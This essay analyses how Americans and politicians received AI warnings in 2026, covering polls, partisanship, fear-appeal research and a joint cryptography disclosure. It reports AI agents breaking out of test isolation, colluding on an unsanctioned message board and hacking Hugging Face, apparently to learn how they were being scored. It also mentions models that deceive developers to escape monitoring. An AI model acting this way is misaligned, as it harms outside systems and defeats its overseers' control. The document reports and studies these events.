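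The second reaction is more dangerous for later warnings, because some of these critics also say that misaligned AI is a fantasy. If a fraud proved them right about neglected present harms, they might gain credibility about misalignment too, as the Taliban apparently gained credibility in Pakistan after the CIA's campaign came to light. Yet the fraud would not be evidence about whether AI systems can pursue unintended aims.

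How far this goes would depend on whether critics treat the two dangers as competing concerns, and many do not. Jones takes both seriously, and Leigh Phillips argued from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that people should stop dismissing real dangers as hype. The Council on Foreign Relations published a view from outside the industry that Anthropic's June warning was right but understated the risks. After a fraud, warnings from people like these would be much harder to dismiss as a company's excuse.

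## How the public and politicians received the AI warnings of 2026

Americans heard several prominent warnings about misaligned AI between July and December 2026, when most of the public distrusted AI companies. No misuse disaster had come first, so this period can't show whether one would lower trust in the people who give warnings. But it is a partial test of the later steps in the argument, which concern whether people who already distrust the companies believe such warnings and how politicians respond to them.

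### From the break-in to the lawsuit

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.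 No criminal was using the agents, so the incident was misalignment rather than misuse.

The investigation was only partly independent, because OpenAI had requested it and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues write that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the last.

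Anthropic had a similar problem. The two companies announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both paused some of their tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that by September, AI companies still could not guarantee that models would not break out again.

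On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked as a researcher for more than two and a half years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press. But he was hopeful about cooperation, because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

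Coxon's posts had 142 million views within about a day and a half. Most of the people who read them had probably never heard of him, so they had no record to judge him by. Axios notes that Dario Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years. Members of Congress responded at once. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a race to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his call for a way to shut AI systems down in an emergency. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. The break-in had already unsettled Washington, but the resignation seems to have done more than the technical reports to make politicians speak up.

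A few days later Amodei published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump rejected it on September 13. He said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

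California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What Americans told pollsters

Several national polls in September asked Americans about the danger, each in different words. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In that poll, 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

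CBS News asked more directly about misalignment. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Between September 24 and 28, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% said it was too fast, 8% said it was too slow, and about a quarter said it was right.

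Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the September figures on concern don't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. They also can't show how many would pass the 30% threshold for costly action in the earlier worked example. The online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a more demanding question between May 29 and June 3, whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 27% said yes (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

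Much of the worry also predated the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a March survey of 1,397 adults, in which 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac repeated the question about daily life in September, after the break-in and the resignation, the figure was 53%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July.

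Answers to one repeated question did change clearly, with opposition to building an AI data center in the respondent's own community rising from 65% in March to 72% in September. But when Quinnipiac asked opponents in March about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, so the increase is weak evidence of growing fear of misaligned AI. On the whole, the warnings reached people who were already uneasy. It is unclear how much the warnings added to that unease, because Quinnipiac did not ask about human survival in March.

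Americans still worry more about misuse than about misalignment. In a September Quinnipiac poll that made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A large AI-enabled fraud would therefore confirm the fear that most people already rank first. It would not necessarily displace the fear of misalignment, since the poll measured only which fear was greater.

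### Whether people who distrust the companies disbelieve the warnings

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. If distrust of the companies made people reject warnings about AI, few of the distrustful should have been concerned about human survival. The two results rule this out. If 74% distrust the leaders and 73% are concerned, the smallest possible overlap is

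74% + 73% − 100% = 47%.

At least 47% of Americans both distrust the leaders of AI companies and are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. They make up at least 64% of those who distrust the leaders.

Distrust may still make some difference to concern. The totals would be the same if 64% of the distrustful and 100% of the other respondents were concerned, which would mean that distrustful people were much less likely to be concerned. They would also be nearly the same if almost everyone who was concerned distrusted the leaders. One would need to compare individual respondents' answers to tell which is the case.

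The Politico poll supports the same conclusion. Only 26% of its respondents thought that AI leaders warn of extinction as a marketing stunt, a charge many commentators made in 2026. If the public resembles Quinnipiac's sample, at most about a third of those who distrust the companies hold this view.

People can distrust a company and still believe in the danger it describes, for several reasons. They may think that AI companies hide bad news, which makes a warning from one unusually persuasive, as the earlier arithmetic showed. They may have listened to other people, such as academics or a researcher who had just resigned. Or they may never have relied on a warning. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who mentioned the film *Terminator* when talking about AI.

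A less flattering explanation is that people who dislike AI accept almost any criticism of it. They would tell a pollster that its makers are untrustworthy, that it will take jobs and that it might kill everyone, without having considered each claim separately. Their concern would be shallow, and good news about AI might weaken it as easily as bad news had strengthened it. The polls can't distinguish this kind of concern from a considered belief.

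The public trusts politicians on AI hardly more than it trusts the companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 51% of registered voters preferred the Democrats on a similar question and 46% the Republicans. Those figures leave little room for people who trust neither party, so the two polls do not show that trust fell over the summer.

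Distrust of companies and politicians may help explain why 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. But each respondent can picture a different independent body, and some of that support would probably disappear once a law named a real one.

### How a danger becomes partisan

Most people don't have time to study a technical danger, so they listen to politicians they already trust. According to the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), when leaders of both parties agree, people who follow politics closely come to share the leaders' view whichever party they support. When the leaders disagree, these people hear both messages but accept mainly their own side's, so their views diverge. People who pay little attention to politics change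 their views least.

Such cues can outweigh a policy's content. In experiments from psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), students judged a generous or a strict welfare plan. Liberal students supported even the strict plan if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even the generous plan if they read that Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the plans on their merits.

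Climate change is the best-known example in the United States of a scientific warning that came to divide people by party. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 about half of the supporters of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. That year Vice President Al Gore, a Democrat, helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. Many Republican politicians opposed the treaty, and some also questioned the science. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought that the effects of warming had begun, compared with about four in ten Republicans, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger.

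In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than skeptical ones from Republicans. Republican voters' skepticism tended to rise after the Democratic messages, which suggests that these voters were reacting against Democrats more than following their own party's politicians. If so, a warning about AI could lose Republican support simply because Democrats were its loudest supporters, whatever Republican leaders said.

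The table compares the parties' supporters on AI. The Politico figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or for Trump in 2024.

| Poll | View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
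| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Politico, September | AI is advanced enough to justify a pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The partisan gap is smaller on whether the danger is real than on most questions about how to respond. In March the parties also differed mainly in how strongly they felt, since 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. On all but two questions in the table, most Republicans or Trump voters gave the more worried answer. The gaps are much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points over climate change in 2008, though the questions are too different to compare exactly.

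Supporters of both parties have also moved in the same direction. Annenberg asked the same survey question about local data centers in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same months, the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, a slightly larger increase than among Democrats. The Republican increase could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation.

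AI does share one of the conditions that made climate change partisan. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump dismisses both the danger and the proposed remedy, and he and his allies call the AI companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. A party leader is thus accusing AI companies of raising false alarms for profit. If other Republican politicians repeat the accusation, their voters may come to agree.

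So far they have not backed him. Cruz called the risks frightening, and many candidates from both parties campaigned against AI expansion before the November elections. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten of each said neither party would.

Opinion on AI therefore differs only mildly by party, but the September polls came too early to show the effect of Trump's opposition. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac finished interviewing about two weeks after he spoke, whereas opinion on climate change took about a decade to divide. The clearest sign of a partisan split would be a fall in the share of Republicans who think AI could destroy humanity while the Democratic share holds steady or rises. A widening gap over a particular bill would be less worrying, since people who agree about a danger can still disagree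 about how to regulate it.

### Whether frightening warnings make people give up

Fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done about a real danger, would keep people from acting on a warning as surely as disbelief would, and more frightening warnings might make fatalism more common.

Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of earlier experiments. They used Witte's theory that people who receive a warning judge how serious the threat is to them and whether they can do anything effective about it. People who think the threat is serious try to control the danger if they believe they can act on it. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear, for instance by not thinking about the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the message is manipulative.

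The results mostly fit this theory. Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes and behavior more than weaker ones, and appeals that paired a frightening threat with a convincing remedy changed behavior most. A frightening threat without a convincing remedy produced the most defensive reactions. If this theory is right, some people who call AI warnings a marketing stunt may do so because the warnings frighten them without giving them anything to do, and fatalism and disbelief would be harder to tell apart than they seem.

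Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reviewed a larger body of research, with 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Messages that aroused fear changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups. This effect is modest, and means that the average person who received a frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they also told people they could protect themselves, and when they asked for a single action rather than a lasting habit. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

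The two reviews agree more than they seem to, because a message can make some people defensive and still persuade more people than it puts off. Together, the reviews are good evidence against the idea that frightening people usually stops them from acting.

But the experiments mostly concerned actions a person could take alone, such as having a medical test or using sunscreen. To help make AI safe, a citizen can vote, write to a representative or join a campaign, but these help only if many others do the same. Such advice may give people much less sense of control than advice about sunscreen, and the reviews offer little evidence about it.

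Polls give a mixed picture of how many people have given up on controlling AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and about six in ten wanted more control. Theusch said in September, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". But people who feel powerless themselves may still think that someone can control AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which they would be unlikely to say if they thought it was impossible.

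Support for a slowdown is also hard to reconcile with widespread fatalism. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. By the same arithmetic as before, at least half of Americans are concerned about human survival and also want companies to slow down or stop, which is at least two-thirds of those who are concerned. Someone sure that nothing would help would have little reason to choose either answer, although agreeing with a pollster takes no effort.

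The Argument's poll is more troubling. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. That group made up more than 90% of the voters who thought extinction was likely. They may be fatalistic, but they may also believe the danger is decades away or tend to give pollsters dramatic answers. The poll also came before the break-in and the resignation, which may have changed people's priorities.

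### What governments did

The public response put little pressure on the federal government to pass binding rules, or too little to overcome the president's opposition. In September, Trump wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On September 29, the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, he announced after a White House lunch that AI companies had agreed to police themselves. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the executives accepted voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules.

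The agreement partly meets the public's wishes, since outside assessments are close to the independent standards that 86% supported. But those respondents had agreed that companies should be *required* to meet the standards. The agreement is voluntary, so it depends on the companies keeping their promise, and three-quarters of the public distrust the companies' leaders.

Congress responded to the alarm with more proposals than decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In mid-September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

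California's lawsuit is the strongest official action against OpenAI over the incident. It depends much less on public opinion, because the state can win by persuading a court that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, without having to persuade voters that misaligned AI could threaten human survival. However, a lawsuit is slow and deals with harm that has already happened. It could still make other companies more careful for fear of being sued.

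Distrust of the people giving the warnings does not explain why the federal government did so little. Trump said the warnings were exaggerated, but he also feared that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down. Many voters share that concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it was important for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, while 81% said safety should come before innovation. It is unclear which they would choose if a safety rule let China catch up. Even if the public had fully trusted AI researchers, there might have been no law in 2026, because a president who puts the race with China first can block one.

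Security agencies acted faster in December on the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in internet cryptography. Governments' own specialists could check those weaknesses.

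## How a warning can be made believable to people who distrust its source

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked people to believe in a danger the companies refused to describe, although most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies. The public, unlike government specialists, could not check the weaknesses in internet cryptography. The episode shows what a distrusted source can offer in place of trust, and where this falls short.

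### The cryptography statement

In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

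Several facts supported the claim. Two competitors had made similar discoveries independently, and each would have had a motive to expose the other's exaggeration. They had also told the US government before the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new methods. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

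Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The companies also acted on their own warning by moving up the switch of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. A rushed switch is expensive and can cause outages, so a company that had invented the danger would be taking on that expense and risk to support a lie.

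All of this support was weaker than it looks. The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, so the American statements were not fully independent of theirs. Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves. The agency also kept its own end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems.

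### How experts and investors received it

The statement is too recent for polls to show whether ordinary people believed it. The available reactions come from experts, investors and officials, and many are about the NSA's warning three days earlier.

After days of rumors that AI had broken encryption, Anthropic published research on November 30 about something different, a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards that had no practical consequences. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused the company of scaremongering. Walsh was right that the published research had broken nothing in use, but the NSA's warning came a day later, and readers who had concluded that the whole subject was a stunt would have been wrong.

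The NSA then told some operators to hurry, while a joint statement it issued the same day with two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and a spy can store encrypted messages now to read later. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared, so many investors took the danger seriously enough to move their money.

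The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised at first that the NSA was urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, since the new methods have been studied less than the old ones and might be easier for AI to break. He then noticed that the agency's guidance told operators to look for certain elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he judged the matter "real and important" because the agency does not make such statements lightly. He added that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness to read a message.

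Other informed people disagreed about which algorithms were at risk. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method, could be vulnerable. But the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda pointed out that the NSA's guidance had not singled out RSA.

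Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many cryptographers see the NSA as a malicious actor, and recalls the Snowden disclosures, which showed that it had put back doors into security standards. He still found the agency the most useful source of technical information that week. Experts could believe its warning without trusting it, partly because of what it recommended. The NSA now accepted hybrid systems, which combine an old method with a new one, although it had previously advised against them. A hybrid stays secure if either half does, so an agency that had secretly weakened the new methods would have little reason to allow it.

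Soghoian complained that the outside experts who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret, leaving everyone else with "breadcrumbs". Withholding evidence can also make the warner seem less than candid when later reports come out. A day after the companies' statement, Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relayed an Axios report of what the companies had told the agency. The statement had not mentioned more computing power, although this would not be an immediate threat to the public.

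The research Anthropic did publish received a much clearer verdict. The company had shared it on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. On the day of publication, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the attack would take vastly more computation than existing attacks. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer. The panel recommended continuing the switch to those standards.

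The panel calls itself independent, and its members serve in a personal capacity. But Kanchwala notes in *'Not An Anthropic Group'* that the panel's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. An Anthropic employee had also made the panel widely known, which led many people to expect an Anthropic announcement.

A warning about misaligned AI would be harder to support in this way. Mathematicians can agree on whether an attack works, and someone who has found one can sometimes prove it without revealing the method, for example by breaking a test key. No comparable test can prove what an AI system is trying to do. The public also had to do very little about the cryptography warning, since the switch was already under way and will reach most people through automatic updates.

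### Confirmation from separate sources

People may distrust the source of a warning because they think it is incompetent or because they think it is dishonest. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards* (Nicholas, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that 32% measured trust in ability, 18% measured trust in intentions, and 42% mixed the two, so it is hard to tell from this research which doubt matters more when people hear a warning. Confirmation by other experts mainly answers doubts about ability. It answers doubts about honesty only if those experts have different motives from the original source.

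Confirmation from separate sources can make a warning more believable. In the earlier worked example, one distrusted expert's warning raised belief in the danger from 10% to 15%. A second, equally distrusted expert would raise it to 22%, and a third to 31%, just above the threshold for costly action. If the second expert were instead as trusted as those in the original example, the two warnings together would raise belief to 59%. These figures assume that each expert judged the evidence separately. If the others only repeat what the first one told them, belief should stay at 15%.

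People sometimes notice whether sources are independent. In experiments published in 1987, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that American students were more persuaded by several speakers with different arguments than by one speaker who gave them all, but this advantage disappeared when the speakers had worked together as a committee. But in a 2019 study by Sami Yousif and colleagues, participants were about as confident in a claim when several news articles relied on the same source as when each article had its own. A joint announcement can therefore persuade people more than it should, and skeptics can later discredit it by showing that every confirmation came from the same place.

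### Warners who pay a price

A source can answer doubts about its honesty by acting against its own interests, which a liar would usually avoid. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read an argument about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

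Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied volunteers who promoted home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not. The researchers did not randomly assign volunteers to install panels, so those who did may have been more committed and better at persuading people. But in online experiments with 1,805 participants, people were more willing to install panels when they read that the organizer had done so.

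AI companies have sometimes spoken against their own interest. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The admission probably hurt Anthropic far less than withdrawing a profitable product would have.

Outsiders also have to be able to see the sacrifice and have no other explanation for it. The companies' early switch to new cryptography protects their own secrets, so they might have wanted it anyway. Restricting a model is even more ambiguous. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and limited its most powerful functions to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this as part of a balancing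 act, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to impress investors before going public. Skeptics could call the restriction marketing, as with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Thresholds announced in advance

OpenAI had some protection against that suspicion because it had defined the critical level before Astra existed. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, that level included, among other things, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A company that says beforehand which results would alarm it can't as easily issue warnings to suit its business, so people have reason to expect fewer false warnings from it, in the terms of the worked example.

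There is little direct evidence that setting warning thresholds in advance persuades the public. Companies write their own thresholds, run many of the tests and can revise the framework, so a threshold is most credible when someone outside the company controls the thresholds, the tests or the revisions. If a company has promised to announce a certain test result and stays silent, an employee or outside tester who knows of the result can show that the company broke its promise.

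### Admitting errors and stating uncertainty

OpenAI said in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Experiments suggest that such an admission can both help and hurt a source's credibility. Friederike Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had people read a science blog in which the blogger, another person or nobody pointed out a flaw in the research. When the blogger did so himself, readers rated his honesty and good intentions higher than when another person did, but his expertise lower than when nobody mentioned a flaw.

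Whether an admission restores trust also depends on what the source did wrong. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return. Apologizing restored more trust than denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. An AI company is therefore likely to gain from admitting that it reacted slowly, but may gain nothing from admitting that it hid a test result. Admissions are also risky when a state is suing the company, and that risk discourages the company from making them but makes them more believable.

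Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read messages about a COVID-19 vaccine that openly described its drawbacks, openly described its advantages, or offered vague reassurance. Candor about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it reduced their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

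These messages came from people offering reassurance. Someone warning about misaligned AI could show equivalent candor by volunteering the evidence against the danger, for example that a model misbehaved only in an artificial test. If the results carry over, this would reduce alarm now but make the next warning more credible. A company that expects to issue only one warning would have less reason to be candid.

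Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than many experts fear. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which 5,780 people read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some versions gave a numerical range around a figure, and others said in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. As with storm warnings, giving a number seems to work better than giving a vague caution.

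Most of those figures were official estimates, and the danger from misaligned AI is much more disputed. In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that giving a margin of error usually had a neutral or positive effect on the audience, while telling people that experts disagree usually had a negative one. Researchers who warn about misalignment can state how probable they think it is with little risk to their credibility, but they can't honestly hide that other researchers disagree.

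### Who could confirm a warning about misaligned AI

By late 2026 several organizations could examine evidence of misalignment from inside a company. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face, has the most relevant experience. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models under voluntary agreements before release. In the United States, the NSA named two government centers in an October announcement, its own Super Intelligence Security Center and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

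The law also requires companies to report some incidents, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized annual summaries, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish reports |

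SB 53 explicitly covers one kind of misalignment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Excluding such tests partly answers the charge that companies stage their alarms, but it leaves gray areas. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on hacking rather than deception.

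Employees are the other source of confirmation, and the only one available if a company hides the evidence. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation by developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws mainly protect reports to authorities, so employees who post warnings on social media have much less protection. Jacob Coxon posted his warning there after resigning, and it probably reached more people than any official report would have.

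### Secrecy, access and party

Most of these checks produce a document that outsiders can read only in part. SB 53 lets companies redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions as far as they can. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it. An evaluator who has seen the hidden passages can state whether they would change the conclusion, but this helps only readers who trust the evaluator. METR played a similar role in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and could read more of it than the public.

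Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. A company can limit what they study, as OpenAI did with METR, or decline to invite back an evaluator whose conclusions it dislikes. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how such dependence can distort reports. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes part of this problem, but the companies still control access.

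Government bodies can have legal powers that METR lacks, but they answer to politicians. The Biden administration founded NIST's center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The NSA's checks on unreleased models are so opaque that Axios likened them to "a secret regulatory regime", Constantin reports. Most Americans want companies to meet independent safety standards, but Democrats may not regard an agency under Trump as independent, and Republicans may feel the same about California's officials.

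A warning may overcome some of this distrust if someone expected to reject it confirms it. Adam Berinsky (2017) tested corrections to the false rumor that President Obama's health-care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. The most effective correction came from a Republican politician, who had a political reason to let the rumor stand. In September the White House called the warnings about AI exaggerated, but in December it shared the companies' cryptography statement. If it ever confirmed a warning about misaligned AI, Republicans would find that warning much harder to dismiss than one from California.
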